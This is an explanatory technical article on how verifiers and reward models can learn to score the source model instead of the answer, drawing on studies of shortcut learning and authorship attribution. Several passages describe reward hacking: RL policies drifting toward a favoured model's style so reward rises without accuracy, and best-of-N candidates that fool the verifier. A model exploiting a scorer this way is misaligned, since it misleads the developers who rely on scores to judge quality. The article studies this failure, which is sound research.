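# When a learned verifier scores the source model instead of the answer, and whether last-layer retraining corrects it

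## Verifiers, reward models and shortcut learning

A verifier is a neural network that estimates whether a language model's answer is correct. A reward model estimates which of several responses people would prefer. Both take a prompt and a finished response and return a numerical score. Developers use them because human grading is slow and expensive, and a language model can produce far more text than people could read.

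A scorer learns from examples that often come from several language models of unequal accuracy. The model that wrote an output is its source model. If one source model is right much more often than another, a scorer can reach a low training error by picking up traces of which model wrote the text, while barely assessing the answer itself. This reliance on the source is called the source shortcut. A possible remedy that takes little compute is last-layer retraining, which refits only the network's final layer.

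The terms "verifier" and "reward model" are used loosely. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, treats "verifier" as another name for a reward model in some contexts. It is more useful to distinguish them by training signal, since verifiers are trained on correctness and reward models are usually trained on human preference.

### What developers do with the scores

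The oldest use for verifiers is choosing among candidate answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) established this approach in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using a dataset of 8,500 grade-school problems. They fine-tuned a language model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a verifier on those marks. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection, here with N equal to 100. On the full dataset, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

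In the same experiments, accuracy rose until the number of candidates, N, reached about 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier. Researchers also use best-of-N to compare scorers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) rated each scorer by the share of test problems on which its top-ranked solution was correct.

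A softer variant is weighted voting, which counts each candidate's final answer as a vote weighted by the verifier's score. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports results for a compressed 7-billion-parameter model on 500 competition mathematics problems. With two candidates, weighted voting reached 72.7% against 70.0% for plain voting, which cannot break ties. With eight, it reached 78.2% against 77.5%, a gap about as large as the standard deviation between repeated draws.

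Developers also use scores to filter data. They sample many outputs, keep the high-scoring ones and fine-tune a language model on them. Wu lists this as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward. The language model writes a response, the scorer scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

A bad score in best-of-N selection affects only one answer, but in filtering and reinforcement learning it changes the weights of the next model, so the error remains after the scorer is no longer used.

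### The network in two parts

Most scorers are language models with a small addition. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, describes the usual construction. The network reads the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, and the developer takes the list of numbers that its last layer holds at the final token. Call this list $h(x, y)$, the features. A linear layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

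$$s(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) = \sum_j w_j\, h_j(x, y)$$

The score often also includes a constant term, which shifts every score equally. The feature extractor $h$ does nearly all of the computation and may have billions of parameters. The final layer $w$ has one weight per feature, typically a few thousand.

The features $h$ can encode properties that bear on an answer's quality, such as an arithmetic error, and properties that need not, such as length, frequent bullet points, or phrasing typical of one source model. The weights $w$ determine how much each property affects the score. The features can therefore contain information about the source model that does not affect the score, provided that $w$ gives that information no net weight.

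The verifier in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* matches the formula almost exactly. It applies a linear layer to the final token's features and uses the generator as $h$, so the features are mostly computed by the time the answer is finished. Adding a short prompt after each answer to ask whether the solution is correct improved results. Cobbe and colleagues used a slightly different design. They reserved one special token in the vocabulary, rescaled the network's output for that token, and used the result as a prediction after every token of the solution.

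### Two training objectives

A verifier's training example is a prompt, an answer and a label $c$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ squeezes the score into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. The standard objective is binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\big[\,c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\,\big], \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot h(x,y))$$

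A score of 2 gives $p \approx 0.88$. The loss is then about 0.13 if the answer is correct and about 2.13 if it is incorrect, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the prevalent way to train verifiers for reasoning tasks. The exact loss may matter little, since Cobbe and colleagues used mean squared error and found that cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

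Training follows the slope of the loss, and for the final layer that slope has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p - c)\, h(x, y)$$

The objective depends only on the prediction, the label and the features, not on why an answer is correct. A feature that is higher on average in correct answers than in incorrect ones will therefore tend to gain weight, whatever it encodes, unless other features already account for the difference.

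The labels can also be wrong, because automatic grading usually checks only the final answer and so accepts solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge such false positives in their data. They also trained scorers on step-by-step labels from human graders. These scorers picked correct solutions more often than scorers trained on final-answer labels, although the two training sets were not directly comparable.

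Reward models usually learn from pairs. For one prompt, an annotator compares two responses and marks one as chosen, $y_c$, and the other as rejected, $y_r$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, supposes that each item has a hidden positive strength and wins with probability equal to its share of the two strengths. Writing each strength as $e^{s}$ turns that share into a sigmoid of the difference in scores:

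$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + e^{s_r}} = \sigma(s_c - s_r)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(w \cdot [\,h(x, y_c) - h(x, y_r)\,]\big)$$

With scores of 2.0 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the model gives the observed preference a probability of about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20.

Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as the textbook points out. The same is true of adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt, whereas a verifier's output is meant to be read on its own as a probability.

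Developers sometimes mix the recipes and train with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. By the textbook's classification, the result is still a Bradley-Terry reward model, whatever its developers call it. Both recipes reward the model for using any feature that separates the two sets of text.

### Verifiers that answer in words

A generative verifier has no separate scoring layer. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. In a second version, the verifier writes a step-by-step check of the solution before giving its verdict. They sampled 32 checks per solution and averaged the probabilities of "Yes".

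In one of their examples, a word problem gives two streaming services at \$10 a month *each*, with 20% off for taking both. The solution being scored overlooks "each" and charges \$8 for the pair instead of \$16. An ordinary verifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier, after working through the steps in writing, gave it 0.0015. Across the grade-school test set, using the generative verifier to select solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

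A language model that answers "Yes" or "No" also ends in a linear layer, with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are therefore $(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h$, where $u$ is a token's row, which is again a weight vector times features. The $w \cdot h$ description still applies when the verifier answers immediately. When it reasons first, $h$ also depends on the reasoning it has written, so a preference for one source model could enter through that text, before the final layer.

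### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. A network can learn a shortcut only if its training data contains a spurious correlation, in which some attribute goes along with the label in most training examples but the link does not hold in general.

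The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a set of images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one image collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the background predicts the label well even though it isn't part of the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

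A conventionally trained network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. It had classified every training image in that combination correctly, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

A held-out test set is unlikely to reveal a shortcut if it has the same correlation as the training set. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task in which stars and moons always appear in particular corners of the image. A network that classifies by position passes every test built the same way, but performs at chance when the shapes appear elsewhere. They add that collecting more data does not by itself remove opportunities for shortcuts.

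The closest precedent for the source shortcut comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions to test how well networks carried over from one hospital system to another. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network had learned to recognise the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. It could then make reasonably good predictions from each hospital's pneumonia rate, despite having learned little about pneumonia. The source shortcut works the same way, with a verifier recognising which language model wrote an answer and relying on that model's error rate.

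The hospital's rate helped the network because it was real information. A source model's track record is also informative. It allows a fair first guess about an unseen answer, but it can't help tell that model's good answers from its bad ones.

Scorers can take shortcuts. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and tested it on a benchmark with graded difficulty. It ranked 91.3% of the easy comparisons correctly but only 41.3% of the hard ones, where surface cues such as formatting are a poor guide to quality and chance accuracy is 50%. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) suspected that their verifiers relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" because small verifiers worked surprisingly well. Those heuristics could not have included the source model, because each verifier learned from a single generator's solutions,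 so the source never varied and could not help predict correctness.

### Groups, worst-group accuracy and AUROC

Sagawa and colleagues form one group for each pairing of attribute and label, which gives four groups for the birds. For scorers, the attribute is the source model, so each group contains all training examples that share one source model and one label, such as "model A, incorrect". Three source models make six groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the scorer does worst. It exposes a shortcut that the average hides, because the scorer's errors are concentrated in the groups where the source model predicts the wrong label, namely the strong model's incorrect answers and the weak model's correct ones.

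Accuracy requires a cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect", commonly $p = 0.5$. Ranking measures don't need one. The most common is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than chance.

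Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three incorrect answers score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer at 0.9 beats all three incorrect ones, for 3 points. The correct answer at 0.4 loses to 0.7, ties with 0.4 and beats 0.1, for 1.5 points. The AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Since only the order matters, the raw score $w \cdot h$ and its sigmoid give the same AUROC.

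The calculation uses only scores and labels, so a scorer can get the 0.75 either by detecting the errors in the three incorrect answers or by detecting that a weaker model wrote most of them. When does a high score reflect the quality of the answer rather than the quality of the model that wrote it?

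## How the source model becomes a proxy for correctness

That depends first on how developers assembled the training data, because several common ways of collecting it tie the source model to the label.

### How training data tie source to label

The source model most simply becomes a proxy for correctness when developers pool training data. They sample answers to the same prompts from several language models, grade them, and train the verifier on all of them. Unless the models are equally accurate, knowing which model wrote an answer helps predict its label. Better grading doesn't change this, because some models would still be right more often than others even if every label were correct.

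Pooled preference data behave in much the same way. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe behind Tülu 3, a family of openly post-trained language models. Its developers collected strong language models' responses to 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score each response. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one. Any model's response can be chosen or rejected, but the better models' responses are chosen more often.

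Geng and colleagues went further and dropped the judge. They paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open language model, used the same approach with a much wider gap between the two models. The chosen responses came from a model that averaged 83.2 on ten benchmarks, and the rejected responses from one that averaged 35.1. In such data, the source model alone determines the label.

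Both teams used the pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to a language model's own probabilities and needs no separate reward model. A reward model trained on the same pairs would be exposed to the same correlation.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strong a cue such pairs create. Take any yes-or-no feature of a response, such as the use of bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the rate at which the chosen model's responses have the feature and $p_r$ the rate for the rejected model's. If the two models write independently, a classifier that looks only at this feature, and guesses when both responses have it or both lack it, picks the chosen response with probability

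$$\text{Acc} = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\,\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

when $p_c$ is the larger rate. If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the other in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 70% of the time, whatever the responses contain. A feature that appears in all of one model's responses and none of the other's gives 100%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models leaves the figure where it is.

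Benchmarks have this problem too. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) criticised testing reward models on pairs in which a stronger model wrote the better response and a weaker model the worse one. Developers build pairs this way to save money, but the two responses then differ in many ways at once. The test therefore can't show whether a reward model detects small errors, and a reward model can score well by favouring the style of powerful models. For mathematics and code, *RM-Bench* instead pairs correct and incorrect answers that were both sampled from GPT-4o. But for 284 harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals that count as correct and an uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful responses, so the source still determines the label. The criticism concerns test sets, but it also applies to training sets, where a scorer can learn the style preference.

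Prompt difficulty can also link the source model to correctness, even when the models are equally capable. Suppose a developer merges two datasets. In one, a model answered easy problems and got 80% right, and in the other, an equally capable model answered hard problems and got 20% right. A scorer trained on the merged set can learn that the second model is usually wrong. When one model is stronger, sending it the hard problems can hide or even reverse its advantage in the data.

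Comparing models' overall accuracy can miss the link between source model and correctness. If model A gets 80% of mathematics problems and 20% of coding problems right, and model B the reverse, both are right half the time on an even mix. But a scorer also reads the prompt, so it can still reach 80% accuracy by combining subject and source. Curci and colleagues make the same point about style features, whose differences can cancel over a whole dataset but remain large within each subject.

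A scorer cannot learn to use the source model as a proxy for correctness when one model writes all the solutions, as in the experiments of Cobbe and colleagues. Lightman and colleagues also used one fixed model at each scale to write all the solutions, and evaluated each scorer on further solutions from the same model. They had graders focus on wrong solutions that their best scorer had rated highly, which changed the balance of right and wrong answers but not the source. With this design, the scorer is never trained or tested on another model's mistakes.

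### An example with two source models

Suppose models A and B each contribute 500 answers, and 400 of A's are correct but only 100 of B's are. A scorer identifies the source model perfectly and assesses nothing else, giving every answer from A a score of 0.8 and every answer from B 0.2.

With a cut-off of 0.5, this scorer labels all of A's answers correct and all of B's incorrect. It is right about 400 answers from each model, so its accuracy is 80%. But it is wrong about every incorrect answer from A and every correct answer from B, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

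The AUROC also looks respectable. There are 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, which makes 250,000 pairs:

| Correct answer from | Incorrect answer from | Pairs | Outcome | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 160,000 | correct answer scores higher | 160,000 |
| A | A | 40,000 | tie | 20,000 |
| B | B | 40,000 | tie | 20,000 |
| B | A | 10,000 | correct answer scores lower | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 200,000/250,000, or 0.80. The within-source AUROC uses only the two middle rows, which compare answers from the same model. The scorer cannot rank these answers, so every pair is a tie and the within-source AUROC is 0.50.

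A second scorer can't tell A from B but does assess answers, ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one 75% of the time, whichever model wrote them. Its pooled and within-source AUROCs are both 0.75. A developer who looked only at the pooled figure would pick the first scorer, which can't judge answers.

The formula from Curci and colleagues gives the same 0.80. In this pool, 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones carry A's signature, and one half plus half of that difference is 0.80. For pairs in which A always wins, the formula would give 1.00, so pooling has weakened the cue, but it can't remove it while A is right more often than B. Curci and colleagues show that pooling removes the cue only when the feature is unrelated to quality across the models in the pool. They note that this condition can fail, for instance if stronger models tend to write longer answers.

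### How easily a network can recognise the source

The scorer's input doesn't include which model wrote an answer, so the shortcut works only if the source can be inferred from the text. Work on authorship attribution, the task of identifying which language model wrote a text, has found that it usually can.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They then fine-tuned a text-embedding network on 10,000 responses from each model to identify which model wrote a given response. On new responses, the network was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With only two candidate models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

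The traces go beyond formatting. On a separate set of four open models, the classifier reached 96.3% accuracy. Telling those models to avoid lists, bold text and other markup lowered accuracy only to 91.4%, and limiting them to one short paragraph lowered it to 93.0%. Shuffling the words of each response barely lowered accuracy, so word choice carries much of the signal. But accuracy stayed above 90% even after another language model rephrased or translated the responses, so some of the signal survives a change of wording.

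Models from one family are harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell to 59.8% among four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25% from guessing. For pairs of these sizes, it ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%. This matters for data built with Geng and colleagues' recipe, which draws both responses from one family. By the formula above, even a partly reliable signature helps predict the label.

Code carries such traces too. According to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), Bisztray and colleagues identified which of five language models wrote a program with 95.4% accuracy. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports more than 97% accuracy for such a classifier on closely related models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) attributes the traces in JavaScript to the structure of the programs.

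These classifiers were all built to recognise which model wrote a text. *READER* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) is more telling for scorers because it didn't train the network. The team collected responses to 500 prompts from each of 50 openly available models. They passed each response through a language model with frozen weights, averaged the features at four positions in the text, and trained a linear probe (a linear classifier on frozen features) to identify which model wrote the response. They tested the probe on prompts that weren't in its training data. The frozen models came from the Llama and Qwen families, which also produced some of the responses.

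From one response, the probe identified the right model out of 50 between 31.0% and 42.4% of the time, depending on which frozen network encoded the text. Guessing would give 2%. When the team combined the evidence from 50 responses by the same unknown model, accuracy rose to between 70.0% and 84.0%, and most of the remaining errors confused related models. A scorer's training pool may contain only a handful of models, which are easier to tell apart than 50. When a linear classifier had to separate just two candidates, the average AUROC from a single response was between 0.96 and 0.98.

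The ordinary features of a language model therefore contain the source in a form that a weighted sum can extract, and a scorer's final layer is a weighted sum. A scorer built on a pretrained language model can use the source as a shortcut without first being trained to identify it. Across nine networks, accuracy at identifying the source model from one response rose with a standard benchmark score (a correlation of 0.94), so moving to a stronger base model may make the source easier to pick up.

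A probe shows only that the information is present, not that a scorer uses it, as READER acknowledges. READER's method also assumes that the model that wrote the text is among the candidates, and it included no closed models. The tests described here used chat, prose, code and requests of the kind sent to software agents. Mathematical solutions, which verifiers usually score, may leave less room for differences in style.

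### Why training picks up the easier cue

An error in an answer can be a single word, while traces of the source model run through the whole response. Liu, Yao and colleagues give the example of three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave a correct explanation a score of 4.48. Changing one word, so that it named the wrong quantum phenomenon, lowered the score only to 4.47, and a longer version with the same error scored 4.66. Sun and colleagues found that the first token of a response was enough to identify its source model with about 50% accuracy.

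Suppose the scorer for the two-source pool has two features. One is $+1$ for answers from A and $-1$ for answers from B. The other is a weak check of the answer's content, which is $+1$ if the answer looks sound and $-1$ if it doesn't, and agrees with the true label 60% of the time for both models. Both weights start at zero, so every prediction is initially 0.5. Using the gradient from the previous section, averaged over the pool, the first training step increases the source weight in proportion to 0.3 and the content weight in proportion to 0.1.

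The source weight therefore grows three times as fast as the content weight. Fitting the source lowers the scorer's average loss from 0.693 to 0.500. This leaves less error to correct, so the gradient on the content weight falls from 0.1 to 0.064.

If training runs to convergence with these two features fixed, the content check gets the same weight it would have received on its own, assuming the two features are independent within each label. The best weights are about 1.39 for source and 0.41 for content. The scorer can still use content to rank A's answers among themselves, but it ranks every answer from A above every answer from B. An answer from A that looks wrong scores $1.39 - 0.41 = 0.98$, or a probability of 0.73, while an answer from B that looks sound scores $-0.98$, or 0.27.

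Real scorers usually adjust their features during training as well, and this probably causes more of the damage. Learning to follow a proof or trace a program is difficult, and the training signal for it weakens once an easy cue has removed much of the loss. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) similarly warns that preference pairs with a large gap in quality may contain simple patterns that teach a reward model fragile features. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, makes the same general point about fake-news detection, arguing that training does not push a classifier to learn content if the publisher's style is easier to extract.

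### Data without counterexamples

The two-source pool at least contains evidence against the shortcut. Judging by source alone gives the wrong label for 200 of its 1,000 answers, so a scorer that judged the answers correctly would achieve a lower loss than one that only recognised the source model. With enough capacity and training, a scorer could learn to judge the answers.

Pairs that always favour the larger model contain no evidence that a verifier should judge quality rather than source. If the larger model's response really is better in every pair, the rules "prefer the better response" and "prefer the response from the larger model" both fit every label and have the same loss, so the outcome depends on which rule the network finds easier to learn. If the smaller model sometimes writes the better response, as Geng and colleagues accept it will, the label still goes to the larger model,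 and the rule about size fits the data better than the rule about quality. More data of the same kind only makes that advantage more certain.

In an experiment in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), the task was to pick the odd one out of five foods, four from one category and one from another. When every training example had four fruits, for instance, "choose the odd one out" and "choose whatever isn't a fruit" gave identical labels. When the four matching foods came from another category, the reward model often did no better than chance, which suggests that it had learned the second rule. The test had only 100 examples.

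Adding assumptions can resolve the ambiguity. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume a particular account of how text arises from spurious and genuine factors, and prove that the genuine factors can then be recovered from data. The guarantee depends on that account being right, which the labels alone cannot confirm.

Researchers disagree about how much harm strong-versus-weak pairs do in practice. Curci and colleagues rebuilt the preference dataset of a 1-billion-parameter model, replacing a pool of models and a judge with fixed pairs labelled by model size. The original data raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source, because the rebuilt dataset removed both the judge and the variety of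 models. However, adding more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models the team trained.

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead found a benefit from pairing responses from unequal models. The rejected responses always came from the same 3-billion-parameter model, while the chosen ones came from progressively stronger models. As the gap between the two models grew, the trained model improved steadily on science and coding tasks outside its mathematical training data. The reasoning in the chosen responses was also better than in the rejected ones by a wider margin, as rated by another language model. Pairs from unequal models clearly contain information about quality.

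The gains are weaker evidence that the training teaches a model to recognise correct answers. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues took both responses in each pair from one model and varied whether the chosen or the rejected one was correct. Even when the chosen answer was incorrect and the rejected one correct, the trained model's mathematics score rose slightly above its starting point of about 71.1%. A language model can evidently gain from preference training on labels that favour incorrect answers, so we can infer little from its gains about how well a scorer trained on the same pairs would judge answers.

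### Is the source legitimate evidence?

One could still defend the scorer, because a verifier's output is supposed to be a probability and a model's track record supports a fair first guess about its answers. As long as the mix of models stays the same, the best possible predictor uses every clue in the text, including clues about which model wrote it.

In the two-feature example, the scorer has a pooled AUROC of 0.83 when it uses both content and source, but only 0.60 when it uses content alone. A developer who removed the source would therefore make the scorer worse at the task it was trained and tested on.

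The argument is correct when a scorer only labels a fixed mix of answers, so a drop in pooled accuracy after a correction isn't necessarily a failure. But developers seldom use a scorer only for that, and how useful it is to know the source model depends on the task.

In best-of-N selection from one model, knowing the source doesn't help, so only the within-source AUROC is relevant. A perfectly recognised source adds the same amount to every candidate's score and doesn't change the ranking. The scorer that uses only the source therefore picks at random, and A's accuracy stays at 80% however many candidates the developer samples. Imperfect recognition can do harm, because a candidate from B that happens to resemble A's writing gets a higher score whether or not it is correct.

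The objection is strongest when the scorer chooses between models. Suppose models A and B each answer every problem once, their errors are independent, and A is right 80% of the time and B 20%. Always choosing A gives 80% accuracy. A perfect scorer would do better only on the 4% of problems where A is wrong and B is right, reaching 84%. Choosing by source alone therefore captures nearly all of the available benefit. It captures much less when the models are more evenly matched. If A is right 60% of the time and B 50%, always choosing A gives 60%, while a perfect scorer would reach 80%.

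Even so, the scorer is an awkward place to store a model's track record, because an accuracy rate held in a network's weights is hard to inspect or update. A developer choosing between models knows which one wrote each answer, so they can instead keep each model's accuracy rate in a table, combine it with a score that reflects content, and update the table when a model changes.

Relying on source becomes a problem when a model is updated. Suppose a new version of B is 80% accurate, up from 20%, but its style has barely changed. The scorer that relies on source still gives B's answers 0.2. Over 500 new answers from each model, the scorer's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, and its pooled AUROC falls to 0.50.

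Much of a model family's style persists between versions. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a system to recognise five model families from the oldest version of each, then tested it on three later versions. It recognised 99.7% of texts from the versions it was trained on and 84.3% from the later ones, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy on the later versions was 74.3% when the subject matter changed as well. A scorer could therefore judge a much better model by its older versions. Ko and colleagues also examined distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of another model (the teacher), and could identify the teacher in every case. A scorer might therefore make the opposite error and give a weak student the high scores that its teacher earned.

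A source model's reputation also becomes a worse substitute for checking the answer as models improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 verifiers on answers from 15 models and found that they missed errors by stronger models more often. Errors by weak models were easier to reject, partly because they often contained surface mistakes such as self-contradiction. A high score based on A's reputation is therefore least reliable on the mistakes that are hardest to catch. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) suggests a standard for what a scorer should use. It assumes that the relationship between an answer's genuine qualities and its reward would stay the same if a different model had written the answer. By that standard, a scorer can count an algebra error against an answer, but not the track record of the model that wrote it.

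Reinforcement learning rewards the model for exploiting the shortcut. At the start, all responses come from the model in training, so they have the same source. Their style still varies, and if the scorer favours A's style, training makes responses that resemble A's more likely. The reward can then rise while accuracy stays the same.

Preference training can amplify a stylistic feature far beyond its level in the training examples. In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer responses with three bold section headings over responses with two, and its average rose from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1. They used DPO and chose the feature deliberately, but a scorer that rewards a model's habits would similarly push reinforcement learning toward more of those habits.

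Benchmarks of reward models offer little protection. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard test, correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, whose scores track best-of-N performance well. But they also found that a high-scoring reward model could give much worse results in reinforcement learning if it came from a different model lineage than the model being trained. Neither result isolates the source shortcut, and a mismatch between two models could do harm in other ways. *One Bias After Another* (2026) provides more direct evidence, finding that the rewards given by reward models in current use rise with a response's resemblance to a particular model's writing.

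## What has been measured in reward models and verifiers

A scorer's features can encode which model wrote a response without affecting the score, so researchers have to examine the scores themselves. But stronger models tend to write better responses, so even a reward model that scored only quality would give them higher scores on average. For a convincing measurement, researchers need to find an effect of the source that quality can't explain, which they have done only in part.

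### Learning which models people prefer

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and COMMUNITY. At the start of each PRISM conversation, a user rates up to four responses, drawn from a pool of 21 language models, on a scale of 1 to 100. The model that wrote the highest-rated response then writes both responses in each later turn. As a result, the two responses can come from different models in about two-thirds of the 57,900 pairs. In COMMUNITY, a single Llama model wrote every response. A reward model can therefore learn to favour particular source models from PRISM, but not from COMMUNITY.

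The team fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 25 times on each dataset, leaving out a different set of users each time. Every preference pair was in the training data of 20 reward models and absent from that of the other five. The team then compared the average probability that these two sets of reward models gave to the user's actual choice:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r)\mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r)\mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

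Counterfactual memorization (CM) is the average probability that reward models trained on a pair give the user's choice, minus the average from models not trained on that pair. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.6, CM is 0.3. CM is zero whether both averages are 0.9 or both are 0.5, so the team also analysed the two averages separately.

A source shortcut should affect both the held-out average and CM. The rule "prefer model A's responses" also applies to pairs the reward model has never seen, so it raises the held-out probability when A wrote the chosen response and lowers it when A wrote the rejected one. The reward model can still fit pairs that break the rule by memorizing them individually, which gives those pairs a high CM.

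To find out which properties of a pair mattered, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response by 84 automatically annotated features, such as length and politeness, and added the datasets' own records, including the source model. They trained a small neural network to predict the three quantities from these features. They then computed SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the separate features. These were the average sizes of the four largest contributions for PRISM, where only the relative sizes matter:

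| Feature group | Pair in training data | Pair held out | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Difference between the user's two ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The source model comes first in every column. The reward models scored some of the 21 models clearly higher than others, and users largely preferred the same ones. The two rankings agreed with a Kendall's tau between 0.81 and 0.85, where 1 means identical order.

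The reward models did worse when a usually preferred model had written the rejected response. The drop was moderate if the pair had been in the training data and substantial if it hadn't, especially for the least preferred models. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associate patterns in each source model's responses with users' preferences and memorize the exceptions. These exceptions resemble the groups on which a verifier does worst when it scores the source model instead of the answer.

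The reward models also did worse when one model had written both responses, particularly on pairs from the training data. A scorer that relied on the source would show this drop, because the source can't help it choose between two responses by the same model. But these pairs come mainly from later turns, where both responses are by the model the user liked best. Those responses may differ less in quality, which would make the pairs harder for any scorer.

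### How far the PRISM result goes

Verhoeven and colleagues caution that their results are associations, not causal estimates of how the reward models work. Establishing a cause would require changing the reward models' internal representations and measuring the effect on the scores. The SHAP values explain the predictions of the small network, which accounted for 52% of the variation in held-out results on PRISM.

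The source model could also stand in for quality that the 84 features fail to capture. Suppose one model gives more accurate advice, and the reward model scores it higher for that accuracy. The small network has no feature for accuracy, so it would attribute the higher scores to the source model. Including the difference between the user's ratings controls for some of this, but a single person's ratings are noisy, and a model's identity can still help predict quality that the ratings miss.

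The ranking of the features also depends on the measure. Verhoeven and colleagues calculated how much of the variation each feature group explained by itself. The source model explained 27% for pairs in the training data, 12% for held-out pairs and 2% for CM. The difference in ratings explained 36%, 30% and 21%. In their discussion, they name large rating differences as the best predictor of memorization. PRISM is therefore better evidence that source is related to the reward models' choices than that source is the main thing they memorize.

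The training setup may have exaggerated the effect. The reward models performed best on held-out data after one pass through the training data, but the team trained them for three to study memorization. Held-out accuracy on PRISM fell from 65% after the first pass to 63% after the third. Each held-out average also rests on only five reward models. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave nearly the same order of importance, but the team doesn't extend its conclusions to models above 10 billion parameters.

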